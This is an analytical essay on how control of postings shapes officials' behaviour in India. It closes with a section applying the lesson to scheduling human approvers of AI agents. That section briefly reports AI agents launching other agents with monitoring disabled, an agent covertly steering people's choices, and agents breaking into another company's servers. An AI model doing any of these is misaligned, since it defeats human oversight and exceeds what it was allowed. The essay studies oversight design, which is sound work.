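A government can avoid a board's advice most simply by not calling a meeting, as the officers' association said Kerala had done for years. It can also interpret the rules narrowly and wait for someone to sue. Kerala's officers needed more than two years to get a final ruling, even with an association to pay for the case. A single officer would usually find it easier to accept an unwelcome transfer than to sue.

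States can also use exceptions to get around these protections. The state decides how long an officer stays in a post outside the cadre list. Under the consolidated *Indian Administrative Service (Cadre) Rules, 1954*, it can give one officer two posts for up to six months without asking the central government, and can fill a cadre post with someone from outside the cadre for up to three months if no suitable officer is available. These provisions help a state that is short of staff, but it can also use them to keep a post from an officer it dislikes.

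Kerala also worked around the list of reserved posts. The Director General of its management training institute was supposed to be an IAS officer, but the state left that post vacant, created a new post of Director and gave it to a retired Chief Secretary. It argued that this was lawful because nobody from outside the service held the reserved post. The tribunal ruled that putting outsiders in IAS posts was illegal, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Setback for govt; CAT intervenes in transfer of IAS officers* (2026).

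Better enforcement would stop much of this. The central government receives the boards' reports, so it could notice when a board never meets. In the Kerala case, however, it said only that it would follow whatever the tribunal ordered. The association had asked the tribunal to make the central government insist on the quarterly reports, which it had abolished seven years earlier.

Yet enforcing the rules in full would not have kept Ashok in agriculture, because his last transfer went through the board and he had served well over two years. The two-year minimum limits when a government can move an officer, but not where it can send them. Suppose an officer is 18 months into a post worth 10 units a year more than the archives, and refuses a minister's request. If the minister obeys the rule, the officer keeps the good post for another six months and then goes to the archives for at least two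 years, losing at least 20 units. The rule delays this penalty without reducing it. The delay protects officers most when an election is near, because a minister who may be out of office in six months cannot credibly threaten a transfer that has to wait a year.

The board's role in recommending postings is the only restriction on where officers are sent, and its effectiveness depends on who sits on the board. The chair signs the transfer orders and reports to the Chief Minister, who can also transfer the other members. Board members therefore have as much to lose from refusing a transfer as the officers whose cases they examine. This makes the board's membership a more basic weakness than the length of the minimum tenure or the lack of enforcement.

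As a partial remedy, the Second Commission had suggested that a minister, the Leader of the Opposition and the outgoing Chief Secretary draw up a list of candidates for the next Chief Secretary, who would serve for at least two years. The Chief Minister would still choose from the list, but could less easily remove the Chief Secretary, who chairs the board, for giving unwelcome advice. The Supreme Court quoted this proposal at length in 2013 but did not order it.

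## What happens when the power to transfer passes to someone else?

A Chief Minister usually has a budget, a majority in the assembly and the authority to give orders, as well as the power to decide postings, so it is hard to tell how much control over officials comes from postings alone. Two Indian cases come close to separating the power over postings from the others. In Delhi, the central government took that power away from the elected government, which kept most of its other powers. In every state, the Election Commission takes over some postings for a few weeks before a vote.

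### Eight days of control in Delhi

Delhi is a Union Territory, which the central government administers through a Lieutenant Governor. But it also has an elected assembly and a Chief Minister, who run most of what a state government runs, except for police, public order and land.

The Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) won the Delhi election in early 2015, while its rival, the BJP, governed the country. That May, the Home Ministry put the Lieutenant Governor in charge of "services". According to ISAS, a South Asia research institute in Singapore, this meant that the Lieutenant Governor would issue the transfer and posting orders for IAS officers in the Delhi government.

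The Delhi government went to court, and the High Court sided with the central government in 2016. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the Lieutenant Governor had to follow the advice of Delhi's ministers, but it did not settle who controlled the civil services. Two of its judges disagreed on that question in 2019.

On 11 May 2023 five judges ruled unanimously for the elected government. As PRS Legislative Research's *The Government of NCT of Delhi (Amendment) Bill, 2023* explains, their argument rests on a "triple chain" of accountability, in which civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to the legislature, and the legislature to voters. If ministers cannot control officials, voters cannot sensibly hold ministers responsible for what officials do.

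The ruling held for eight days. On 19 May the central government issued an ordinance, a temporary law made without Parliament, that took services away from Delhi again. Parliament replaced it with an Act that August. Postings now go through a three-member National Capital Civil Services Authority:

1. The Chief Minister chairs it. The other members are Delhi's Chief Secretary and its Principal Home Secretary, both of whom the central government appoints.
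2. The Authority recommends transfers and postings by majority vote, so the two officials can outvote the Chief Minister.
3. The Lieutenant Governor approves the recommendation or sends it back, and has the final decision if they still disagree.

A Chief Minister therefore needs the support of at least one official who owes their post to the central government, and can still lose with that support. Two members make a quorum, so the officials could apparently meet without the Chief Minister. The ordinance required an annual report to Parliament and the Delhi assembly, but the bill that replaced it dropped this requirement.

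The central government can also claim to speak for voters. The Leaflet's *Delhi government, not LG, controls bureaucracy* quotes the Supreme Court's description of India's two levels of government as "a dual manifestation of the public will". The Court decided which of two elected governments should control Delhi's officials, so it did not have to choose between politicians and a neutral body.

### Whom Delhi's officials answered to

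When the Lieutenant Governor controlled postings in Delhi, officials bypassed their ministers, as one would expect. The Hindu reports that officers were sending policy files straight to the Lieutenant Governor when the Delhi government went to the Supreme Court.

But the officials may simply have been following the law. The 2016 High Court judgment had given the Lieutenant Governor "complete control of all matters" in Delhi, and an official who believed that would have sent him the files even without fearing a transfer.

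The years from 2018 to 2023 would be a better test, because the Supreme Court had by then told the Lieutenant Governor to follow ministers' advice, but the Lieutenant Governor still decided postings. Control of postings would be the likelier explanation if officers went on bypassing ministers as often as before, and the law would be the likelier one if they largely stopped. Researchers could check how often officers bypassed ministers from the dates and routes of files, which the departments presumably still have.

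The eight days in May 2023 were too short to show much, and later behaviour is harder to interpret because the new Act requires department heads to bypass their own minister in some cases. They must tell the Lieutenant Governor, the Chief Minister and the Chief Secretary directly about anything that might cause a dispute with the central government.

The Authority went several months without a meeting, partly because the Chief Minister, Arvind Kejriwal, spent six months of 2024 in prison. Meanwhile, senior posts in health, education, revenue and excise needed filling. The two officials do not seem to have used their majority to act without Kejriwal, so they may have been unwilling to use all the power they had on paper. After Atishi succeeded him that September, the Authority met and the Lieutenant Governor announced the transfer of more than 30 IAS officers, according to Indian Masterminds'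 *Major Administrative Reshuffle in Delhi*.

The BJP won Delhi's election in February 2025, so one party now leads both the Delhi and national governments. Large reshuffles continue, and The Patriot's *Bureaucratic reshuffle* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Delhi's services department gave new postings or extra duties to 72 senior officers, half of them from the IAS. An official who satisfies one government will now usually satisfy the other, so it is no longer possible to tell from Delhi's case which government its officials obey.

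The central government has another way to move Delhi's officers that predates the Authority. They belong to a cadre that serves Arunachal Pradesh, Goa, Mizoram and the Union Territories, and the Home Ministry moves them between these places. In July 2026 it transferred 21 IAS and 40 police officers in a single order, described in *MHA Reshuffles 61 AGMUT Cadre IAS, IPS Officers in Major Administrative Overhaul* (2026). One IAS officer went from Mizoram to Delhi, and a police officer went from Delhi to Arunachal Pradesh, in the far north-east. The 2023 ruling concerned posts within Delhi. If it had stood, a Delhi minister could have promised an officer a good post there, but probably could not have stopped the Home Ministry from sending that officer to the Andaman and Nicobar Islands.

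Jammu and Kashmir, another Union Territory, has had an elected government since 2024, but its Lieutenant Governor still orders transfers. In October 2026 he transferred 49 officers, including 42 from the IAS, according to The Pioneer's *J-K transfers 49 officers, Odisha transfers seven IAS officers in bureaucratic reshuffle* (2026).

### The Election Commission's three-year rule

The Election Commission moves officials, regardless of how well they do their jobs, because those with local friends or long service under the same politicians might favour a candidate when they run an election.

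The Election Commission bars anyone directly connected with an election from serving in their home district, or in a district where they have spent three of the last four years. For the 2026 elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu and West Bengal, it counted service up to 31 May 2026 and told the states to report by 28 February that they had complied, according to The Statesman's *Election Commission orders strategic transfers to safeguard fair assembly polls in 2026*. In October it gave the same instructions to five states that vote in early 2027. The Hitavada's *EC orders transfer of some categories of officers linked to polls* (2026) lists District Officers' deputies, tehsildars, and police from sub-inspector upwards among those covered. Doctors, engineers, teachers and officials at state headquarters are exempt.

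The rule determines which officers must leave, but the state government still decides where they go and who replaces them. A Chief Minister can therefore obey the rule and put another loyalist in the post. States have also moved officers only to a neighbouring district. Eastern Mirror (2024) reports that in February 2024 the Commission told most states not to post transferred officers within the same parliamentary constituency, and said that compliance must not be "camouflaged".

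This rule gives the Commission little discretion. It requires the transfer of officers in their fourth year in a district, but not of those in their second year in a district far from home, regardless of how cooperative they have been or what the commissioners think of them. The Commission has more discretion in using its other power, which is to remove particular officers and name their successors.

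### West Bengal in 2026

The Commission used this second power on a large scale in West Bengal, where Chief Minister Mamata Banerjee's Trinamool Congress faced the BJP. On 15 March 2026, hours after announcing the election dates, it began removing the state's most senior officials, including the Chief Secretary, the home secretary and the police chief. All worked at state headquarters, which the three-year rule exempts.

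The Commission named the replacements, gave the state until 3 pm the next day to report that they had started work, and barred the removed officials from election posts until the vote was over, according to India TV (2026). It said it wanted a peaceful, unbiased election, as Onmanorama's *EC removes West Bengal Chief Secretary, DGP ahead of assembly polls* (2026) reports. In a letter quoted by ETV Bharat (2026), Banerjee protested that the Commission had not accused any of the officials of misconduct or breaking a rule.

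Two weeks later the Commission replaced the heads of 170 police stations, according to News On AIR's *Election Commission removes Officers-in-Charge of 170 police stations in West Bengal* (2026). By mid-April it had moved more than 1,000 administrative and police officers in the state.

A resident, supported by the state government, asked the Calcutta High Court to stop the transfers. The court refused on 31 March, for reasons set out in Verdictum's *No Step-Motherly Treatment*. It found no evidence of bias, because the Commission had moved similar or larger numbers of officers in several other states. It also found that the state would not be paralysed, since other officers had taken over every post, and the new Chief Secretary and home secretary were senior to the people they replaced. Finally, it held that the resident had shown no injury to the public, and that officers who objected could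 bring their own cases.

The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 16 April. It said such transfers were common before elections and spoke of a "trust deficit" between the state and the Commission. But it left open whether the Commission must consult a state before moving its officers, according to News On AIR's *Supreme Court dismisses plea against ECI's officer transfers in West Bengal* (2026). The judges also said that officials often accept transfers to get better postings, which makes the bureaucracy look compromised to the public (*SC rejects plea against ECI's decision to transfer officers in WB*, 2026).

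These rulings establish that the Commission probably had the power to make these transfers, but not that it used that power impartially. The number of transfers is a weak test of bias. The Commission also removed officials that spring in Kerala and Tamil Nadu, but parties opposed to the BJP governed those states too, so a Commission that favoured the BJP might have removed officials there as well as in West Bengal. Assam, which voted that spring under a BJP government, would be a better comparison, though West Bengal's long history of election violence could justify more removals there than in Assam.

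The election result does not settle the question either, because the effect of the transfers is hard to separate from that of changes to the voter rolls. Jain (2026) reports in *Wrong To Say SIR Adjudicated Deletions Led To Trinamool Loss* that critics blame Trinamool's defeat in 31 seats on names deleted from the rolls, and that the Commission disputes this.

On 5 October 2026 the Commission replaced another officer, the head of the police station in Nandigram, also in West Bengal, a day before polling there. It again gave no reason, according to The New Indian Express' *ECI orders replacement of Nandigram police station IC a day before polling* (2026). An outsider cannot tell whether it had a good reason, just as with a Chief Minister's "administrative reasons".

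### How much can a temporary scheduler control?

The Commission's power ends with the election, and then the Chief Minister decides postings again. Suppose an officer's post is worth 10 units a year more than one in the archives. If the Commission removes the officer for two months, the officer loses less than 2 units. A Chief Minister who wins can send the officer to the archives for two years, and the officer would then lose 20 units. If the Chief Minister has an 80% chance of winning, the expected loss from that threat is 16 units.

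But if the opposition takes power, it may also punish officers who helped the Chief Minister. That threat is worth 4 units, which leaves the officer 12 units better off siding with the Chief Minister, much more than the Commission can take away. In an evenly balanced election the two parties' threats cancel out, and the Commission's small penalty could decide what the officer does. Where one party is expected to win easily, threatening officers has little effect, so the Commission has to replace them.

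Replacing the officers could be enough. If the Commission picks impartial replacements, it protects the vote from the Chief Minister. If it picks officers who favour the BJP, it does what President Moi did in Kenya when he posted loyal officers to places where an election depended on them.

A body that runs an election without controlling officers' careers may struggle to command them. A separate State Election Commission runs West Bengal's village elections. *Orders went directly to police, bypassing poll body* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that its former head, Rajiva Sinha, alleged that orders during the 2023 vote went directly to the police and bypassed his commission. He has an interest in blaming others for how that election went. If he is right, the commission's formal authority over the police for a few weeks counted for less than the power of whoever would decide their next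 posts.

### Who chooses the commissioners?

In March 2023 the Supreme Court ordered that a panel of the Prime Minister, the Leader of the Opposition and the Chief Justice recommend election commissioners until Parliament passed a law. The law Parliament passed later that year replaced the Chief Justice with a minister whom the Prime Minister nominates. The government therefore has two of the three votes, as the central government's appointees do on Delhi's Authority.

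The law is being challenged in the Supreme Court. On 23 September 2026 two judges disagreed about whether a larger bench should hear the case, and passed that question to the Chief Justice. One of them, Dipankar Datta, wrote that the minister "cannot be expected to defy his own nominator", Prokerala's *CEC, ECs appointment law* (2026) reports. The other, Satish Chandra Sharma, thought no earlier judgment had settled whether Parliament could leave out a neutral member. Datta added that the Commission must both be independent and appear independent, according to Choudhury's *Supreme Court delivers split verdict on Centre's demand*.

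Datta's point about the minister applies at least as strongly to the officials on Delhi's Authority and the senior officials on a state's Civil Services Board, whose postings depend on the government they are supposed to restrain. It applies less well to the election commissioners once they are in office. The Constitution lets Parliament remove a Chief Election Commissioner only by the procedure for removing a Supreme Court judge, so a government that regrets its choice can do little about it.

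Some evidence suggests that not all commissioners do as they are told. The same government-controlled panel chose all three current members, but two of them reportedly objected in writing at least 14 times in ten months to decisions about the voter rolls that they said had been taken without their knowledge. The Commission replied that such notes were a routine part of its work and that the full Commission had approved its decisions unanimously, according to The New Indian Express' *EC says reported internal objections were routine, rejects questions over its functioning* (2026). If the reports are accurate, being chosen by that panel did not keep the two members silent, but the government may not have needed their silence if the third member could act without them. None of the reported objections concerned transfers.

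### The plan to call state officers to Delhi

In January 2022 the central government proposed to take some of the Chief Ministers' power over IAS officers. These officers sometimes leave their state to work for the central government for a few years, an arrangement called deputation. In practice the state, the central government and the officer all had to agree. Daniyal, a journalist at Scroll.in, explained at the time that the proposed amendments to the service's rules would have let the central government summon an officer even if both the state and the officer objected.

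The central government was short of IAS officers. Only 6.6% of them were on deputation to it, down from 14% in 2014, although the ceiling was 40%. Daniyal acknowledged the shortage but still saw the proposal as a partisan move against the BJP's opponents, who by then mostly held power in the states.

A Chief Minister facing a hostile central government could have lost a trusted official at any time. Officers would also have had to consider what the central government thought of them, because a Chief Minister could no longer promise to keep them. This might have protected some officers. An honest officer stuck in a state archive might have welcomed a transfer to the central government, and a state government would have had less power over someone who could leave without its permission. But the amendments would have let the central government choose whom to rescue. If officers had been able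 to leave whenever they wanted, they would have had the same way out without depending on a second set of politicians.

States objected, including some governed by the BJP's allies. These allies had little reason to expect punishment from a friendly central government, so they presumably valued the power itself or did not expect to be allies forever. The central government does not appear to have brought the amendments into force.

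Daniyal also predicted that states would respond by relying more, as Tamil Nadu already did, on their own civil services, which the central government does not control. The power to transfer officials gives less control if someone else can choose which officials do the important work.

### Does control follow the scheduler?

The central government overturned a unanimous Supreme Court ruling in eight days to regain control of postings in Delhi. Politicians who fight this hard over postings evidently believe that postings give them control over officials. But there is little evidence of how officials actually behave. Most of it is files that went to the Lieutenant Governor, and there is also an innocent explanation for those.

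Giving the power to an independent body might remove the means of control or hand it to whoever appoints the body. The outcome depends on whether the appointer can still reward or punish the members afterwards. The central government can do so to the officials on Delhi's Authority for as long as they serve. A government can't do so to an election commissioner with a secure term, but it can still appoint someone who already agrees with it and so needs no instructions.

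Secure terms therefore protect the people who decide transfers from pressure, but they don't stop whoever appoints those people from choosing sympathetic ones. A fixed rule can guard against both. The Election Commission's three-year rule would move the same officers whether the BJP or its opponents had chosen the commissioners, while the removals in West Bengal could have depended on who chose them.

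The two possibilities also predict different things, which researchers could check:

- **Which officers the Commission removes.** An impartial Commission would treat similar officers alike whichever party governed the state. To test this, researchers would need its reasons for each removal, or at least the complaints against officers it left in place.
- **What happens when the central government changes.** Commissioners keep their posts when a new party takes power. If removals then started to fall on the new government's opponents, the commissioners would be responding to whoever is in office. If they kept falling on the old government's opponents, selection would be the better explanation. An impartial Commission should show neither pattern.
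- **What officials do while they stay in post.** If control follows the scheduler, decisions such as which projects to approve, and how quickly, should shift when the power over postings changes hands, even among officials whom nobody moves. The shift should be smaller among those about to retire.

The last of these would be the most informative because it would measure control directly. Researchers could look for it in Delhi at several dates, including May 2015 and May 2023, but they would have to separate the effect of power over postings from the effects of other powers that the courts and Parliament moved at the same time.

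## Would whoever schedules AI approvers gain the control that rotation was meant to prevent?

An approver is a person who must sign off an AI system's proposed action or decision before it takes effect. Organisations use approvers because AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can make mistakes that are hard or impossible to undo. A single approver could grow careless or corrupt, so it seems sensible to rotate the job among several people, but then someone has to decide whose turn it is.

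Whoever schedules AI approvers would have a lot of control over what gets approved if they could pick the approver after seeing the request, and much less if the approver were chosen at random. Nobody appears to have studied this in a real organisation, so the case for concern rests on evidence about civil servants and on what companies and governments have published about overseeing AI.

### Why approvers might take turns

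The best evidence concerns habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects over about seven months of 2025. Each reviewed at least ten submissions, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while they wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

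The AI agents may have improved and deserved more approvals. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and better code would also attract fewer comments. They linked the rise in approvals to each reviewer's experience and not to the date, which is some evidence against this explanation. But reviewers gain experience as the months pass, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

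One recommendation is to rotate reviewers so that no one person reviews too large a share of an AI agent's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest moving people between tasks and dividing high-stakes oversight into shifts. They argue that approving an AI system's work for long periods wears down people's attention, and that relying on AI wears down the skills they need to judge it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of what the user wants.

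An approver who works with the same team for years may gradually adopt its assumptions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that regulators often rotate staff to prevent this "cognitive capture", but it applies the idea to AI systems that oversee other AI systems, not to human approvers.

Nobody seems to have proposed in print that organisations rotate human approvers to prevent bribery, but the argument is easy to make. An approval can be worth a lot to the person asking for it, and in Abbink's laboratory game firms offered smaller bribes when they met a new official every round. Inside a company, a colleague who runs another team can repay an approval with a favour the next year instead of money.

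These problems call for different kinds of rotation. Tired approvers need a break after a few hours, while approvers who have grown too close to a team need to move after a year or two. A cap on each person's share of the reviews might be enough to prevent habitual approval. None of these measures requires letting anyone freely choose who reviews when. However, neither Yu and colleagues nor Mitchell and colleagues discuss who should draw up the schedule.

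### Who assigns approvers now

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the companies that build these systems to make sure overseers can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article has no rules on how long overseers serve, whether they rotate or who may remove them.

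The Act leaves those choices to the company or public body that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves it the "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" in doing so. An overseer removed for overriding the system too often might argue that they never had real authority, but neither article explicitly protects them. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the postponement from August 2026.

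At the companies that build the most advanced AI, senior people still make the biggest decisions, such as whether to release a model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) names chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and "responsible scaling officers", who oversee a company's safety policy. These roles don't rotate, so the closest equivalent to scheduling is the power to appoint people to them.

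Scheduling will matter more if companies add approvals at lower levels. Anthropic is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as AI does more of its research, but according to Pistillo and colleagues it has not yet said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of the decisions reserved for humans and to test whether the people making them catch flawed proposals. They do not ask companies to disclose who picks those people.

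Approvals may also become fewer and more important. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes, and calls for human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible the action is. If a company asks for ten approvals a year instead of ten thousand, it matters much more who gives each one.

### Do the conditions for control hold?

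A Chief Minister's control over officials depends on four conditions: posts differ in value, the minister has discretion over who gets them, the minister has an interest in what officials decide, and officials care about their next post. For AI approvers, some of these conditions hold more fully than others.

Turns on a rota may not differ much in value. Someone who approves AI decisions one week in twelve and has an ordinary job the rest of the time may be glad to be skipped. A turn is worth more if approving is a full-time job, carries extra pay or gives the approver a say in important launches. Even then, an approver who loses a turn usually loses less than a District Officer who is sent to the archives.

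Discretion is common, because organisations have it unless they give it up, and the AI Act does not make them do so.

A personnel office that schedules approvers may only want every shift covered, but a head of product who schedules them while waiting for approval to launch cares a good deal about the outcome. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee an AI system if they benefit from its output. The same rule ought to cover whoever picks the overseer, though Mitchell and colleagues do not extend it that far.

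Approvers vary in how much they care about their next turn on the rota, but most presumably care much more about keeping their jobs. A company can usually dismiss an approver, which is the biggest difference between approvers and Indian officials. An executive who can already threaten to dismiss an approver does not gain a stronger threat by also controlling the rota.

Control of the rota may still give the executive a more believable threat than dismissal. Suppose an approver would lose 40 units by being dismissed and 3 by being dropped from the rota. Dismissing someone for refusing a request could lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity, so the approver puts the chance of dismissal at 5%, an expected loss of 2 units. Dropping someone from the rota takes a minute and needs no explanation. If the approver is sure it would happen, the expected loss is the full 3 units.

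Some approvers will also be civil servants, because governments use AI systems in policing, border control and public benefits. Where the law protects these approvers from dismissal but not from reassignment, they are in much the same position as the officials in India and Ghana.

But if approvers differ in what they will accept, the scheduler can pick one who will say yes rather than frighten one into it, much as the politician in Iyer and Mani's model picks loyal officials.

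Control through assignments is easier to exercise over AI approvers than over District Officers, because a scheduler can assign an approver to a single request without affecting other work. A District Officer handles everything from land disputes to flood relief, so a Chief Minister who replaces one to get a permit signed disrupts the rest of the officer's work.

The scheduler also knows more than a new Chief Minister, who has to guess at officers' loyalties. Researchers who study those loyalties rely on clues such as caste, whereas an organisation that logs its approvals has a record of every decision. Yu and colleagues recommend showing reviewers how their own approval rates change over time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how often people disagree with an AI system and how long they take to decide, although they warn that employers could use the data for other purposes, such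 as performance evaluation. A scheduler could use the same data that helps identify tired approvers to choose who will be on duty for a doubtful request.

The scheduler could then avoid blame. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns organisations against adding a human to a decision to deflect accountability for what the system does. If a launch goes wrong, the record will show that a qualified person approved it, but it may not show that the scheduler chose that person because the other candidates would have refused.

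### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how little outsiders may learn about why a company removed someone. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had done, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, Associated Press, 2026).

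The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Korbak said talking to METR was his job and he received no further details. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, as Chan also reported.

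It is unclear from the public record who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak confidential information, and describing the information in public could make the leak worse. But a company that wanted to get rid of its critics could give the same explanation. Outsiders face a similar problem when an Indian government moves an official for "administrative reasons".

The case bears on how secure an approver at such a company would feel, but it is not evidence that OpenAI removed anyone for refusing a request, since none of the coverage describes the three as approvers. The three wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement about safety. If they are right, their colleagues may have become more cautious, whatever OpenAI's real reason for the dismissals was.

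The dismissals also became international news by the day OpenAI confirmed them. A company that took an awkward approver off next week's rota would attract much less attention.

### Twelve approvers and one doubtful request

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the method of choosing an approver matters. A company has 12 approvers, and a team submits a doubtful request that one of them will decide. Three would pass it and nine would refuse it.

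| How the company picks the approver | Chance that the request passes |
|---|---|
| Random draw from the 12 | 25% |
| Random draw, after someone replaces two sceptics with people who would pass it | 42% |
| Published weekly rota, and the team chooses when to submit | 100%, after a wait of up to three weeks |
| The scheduler chooses freely | 100%, with no wait |

A scheduler with a free choice only has to pick one of the three approvers who would pass the request. The other nine can't stop it, however honest and fearless they are, because the request never reaches them. Replacing two sceptics helps much less if a draw still decides who sits, since it only raises the number who would pass the request from three to five out of twelve.

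The published rota prevents favouritism by the scheduler, but it can still let teams shop for a lenient approver. Suppose the three lenient approvers sit in weeks 1, 5 and 9 of a 12-week cycle. A team whose request is ready in week 2 can hold it for three weeks, until week 5, and no team has to wait longer than that. This works only if the team knows or can guess which approvers are lenient, but colleagues usually have a good idea.

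Whoever sets the order of the rota also has some influence. If the three lenient approvers sat in consecutive weeks, a team that had just missed them would have to wait nine weeks, which might be too long for a launch. A scheduler could spread these approvers out to help requesters or bunch them together to make approval harder to get.

Requiring two approvers makes a draw much safer. The chance that both people drawn would pass the request is 4.5%, or 15% after two sceptics are replaced. The AI Act already requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on certain kinds of biometric identification, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. But requiring two approvers does not stop a scheduler who can choose both, because three of the 12 would pass the request.

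Adding a second approver also makes sound requests more likely to fail. If one of the 12 approvers refuses everything, a sound request fails 8% of the time with one approver and 17% of the time with two.

Real approvers are less predictable than these. A scheduler may misjudge someone, and a lenient approver may notice a problem that the scheduler hoped they would miss. But the scheduler does not have to be very accurate. A chosen approver who passed the doubtful request only 75% of the time would still pass it three times as often as one drawn at random.

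### Who could hold the rota?

An executive could schedule the approvers. The head of the team that needs approvals knows the work and the approvers, and can fill a gap at short notice, but also has the most to gain from approval. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* treats it as a basic principle that those being regulated should not control their regulators. An executive from another part of the company would be better, although both executives may have bonuses or shares that depend on the same launch.

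A board committee could schedule the approvers. Directors are less involved in any single launch, and the committee can include people whose pay does not depend on the launch. But a committee that meets four times a year cannot choose each day's approver. It would have to adopt a rule or leave the daily choice to staff, and if those staff report to the executive, the executive would keep most of its influence over who is chosen. Directors may also depend on management to tell them which approvers do good work.

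An outside scheduler, such as a regulator or an independent organisation, need not have a stake in whether a product launches on time. It would still have to know who is qualified and what each request involves, so the company would have to share confidential information. The OpenAI dispute shows how contentious that can become. Pistillo and colleagues also describe the most extensive independent assessment so far of how far an AI company had automated its research. Most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the published version, and the assessors' planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through. An outside scheduler that relied on the company's goodwill for access or fees might hesitate to upset it.

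Someone has to write the scheduling software's rules and can change them, even though the software itself has no career to protect or friends to reward. An apparently neutral rule can also favour lenient approvers. Suppose the software sends each request to whoever is free next, and there is always a queue. If three lenient approvers take 10 minutes per request and nine sceptics take 30, each group handles 18 requests an hour. The lenient approvers, a quarter of the total, therefore decide half of the requests without anyone having intended it.

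If the scheduling software is itself an AI agent, or if AI agents can alter it, an AI system might influence who reviews its own work. This is plausible, since Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring switched off. A simple lottery program that the company's agents cannot access would be safer than a sophisticated one they can access.

An outside body seems best placed to choose the pool of approvers, and simple software seems best placed to draw from it. An executive may be the right person to schedule holidays and night shifts, as long as this does not also let them decide who hears a particular request.

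### Fixed terms

A company could appoint each approver for a fixed term and bar anyone from removing them during it for refusing a request. Whoever sets the rota would then lose most of their power to threaten approvers with it. Approvers could still lose their ordinary jobs, so to keep them independent the company would also have to restrict dismissal during the term or promise a comparable job afterwards. It might instead hire approvers from outside who do not depend on it for their next job.

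Fixed terms slow down a scheduler who wants to change the pool, but they do not stop one who also fills the vacancies. Suppose the 12 approvers serve three-year terms and four leave each year, three of them sceptics on average. If the scheduler replaces all four with lenient people each year, six of the 12 will be lenient after one year and nine after two. A randomly drawn approver would pass the doubtful request 50% of the time after one year and 75% after two.

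Longer terms would slow this down but would also bring back the problems that rotation was meant to solve. An approver who serves for six years has more time to become attached to a team and is more worth bribing. The company would also be stuck for longer with any approver that turned out to be bad at the job.

### Drawing the approver after the request arrives

Under this remedy, the team has to submit its final request before anyone knows who will decide it, so the team cannot wait for a friendly approver and the scheduler cannot assign one. In the example, this lowers the chance of approval from 100% to 25%.

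The draw works only if the team cannot get a new approver after a refusal. A team that could withdraw a refused request and resubmit it to a different approver would have a 62% chance of success within three attempts. A resubmitted request should therefore go back to the approver who refused it, or at least carry a record of the refusal. Someone the requesters do not control also needs to run the draw or check it afterwards, because a secret draw is easy to rig.

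A draw is also much better at stopping a single request than at stopping every one of many. If a company submits ten different doubtful requests in a year, each with a 25% chance of approval, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets through. That may be tolerable for small decisions, but not if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

The largest drawback of drawing approvers by lot is inexperience. If a company makes 24 major requests a year and draws from 12 approvers, each will decide about two. They may have no recent practice and know little about the system they are asked about. The company could limit the draw to specialists, but if only three people understand a subject, everyone will soon know how each of them tends to decide.

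An inexperienced approver has to rely on the briefing attached to the request, and an AI system may have written that briefing. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly assigned to favour. That figure does not show how often they would have chosen the same option unaided, and research choices differ from formal approvals. But if the 12 approvers in the example followed the system's briefing that often, the doubtful request would pass 86% of the time, whichever approver was drawn.

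Frequent rotation could therefore shift control from the scheduler to whoever writes the briefings, or to the AI system itself. That would be a bad result if approval is meant to check that system. An independent briefing by separate staff would help, but it would cost money and create another group whose appointment matters. Approvers could also keep in practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests leaving a share of decisions for people to make themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. Both would slow down the organisation, which bought the AI system partly to work faster.

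### Removing a careless approver

Some approvers will deserve to lose the job, for example because they approve everything unread, miss obvious flaws or leak confidential material. A ban on removal would protect them along with the honest ones, so a better rule would allow early removal but require written reasons.

India's experience suggests that written reasons do little by themselves. Someone who did not order the removal has to read them and be able to reverse it. Publishing the reasons in full is often impractical, because they may concern a trade secret or someone's health. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, an independent panel could have examined the alleged breach in private and then said publicly whether it justified dismissal. This would take time, and a company would want to suspend a suspected leaker at once. If another draw supplied the replacement, the company could do that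 without gaining control over a particular decision.

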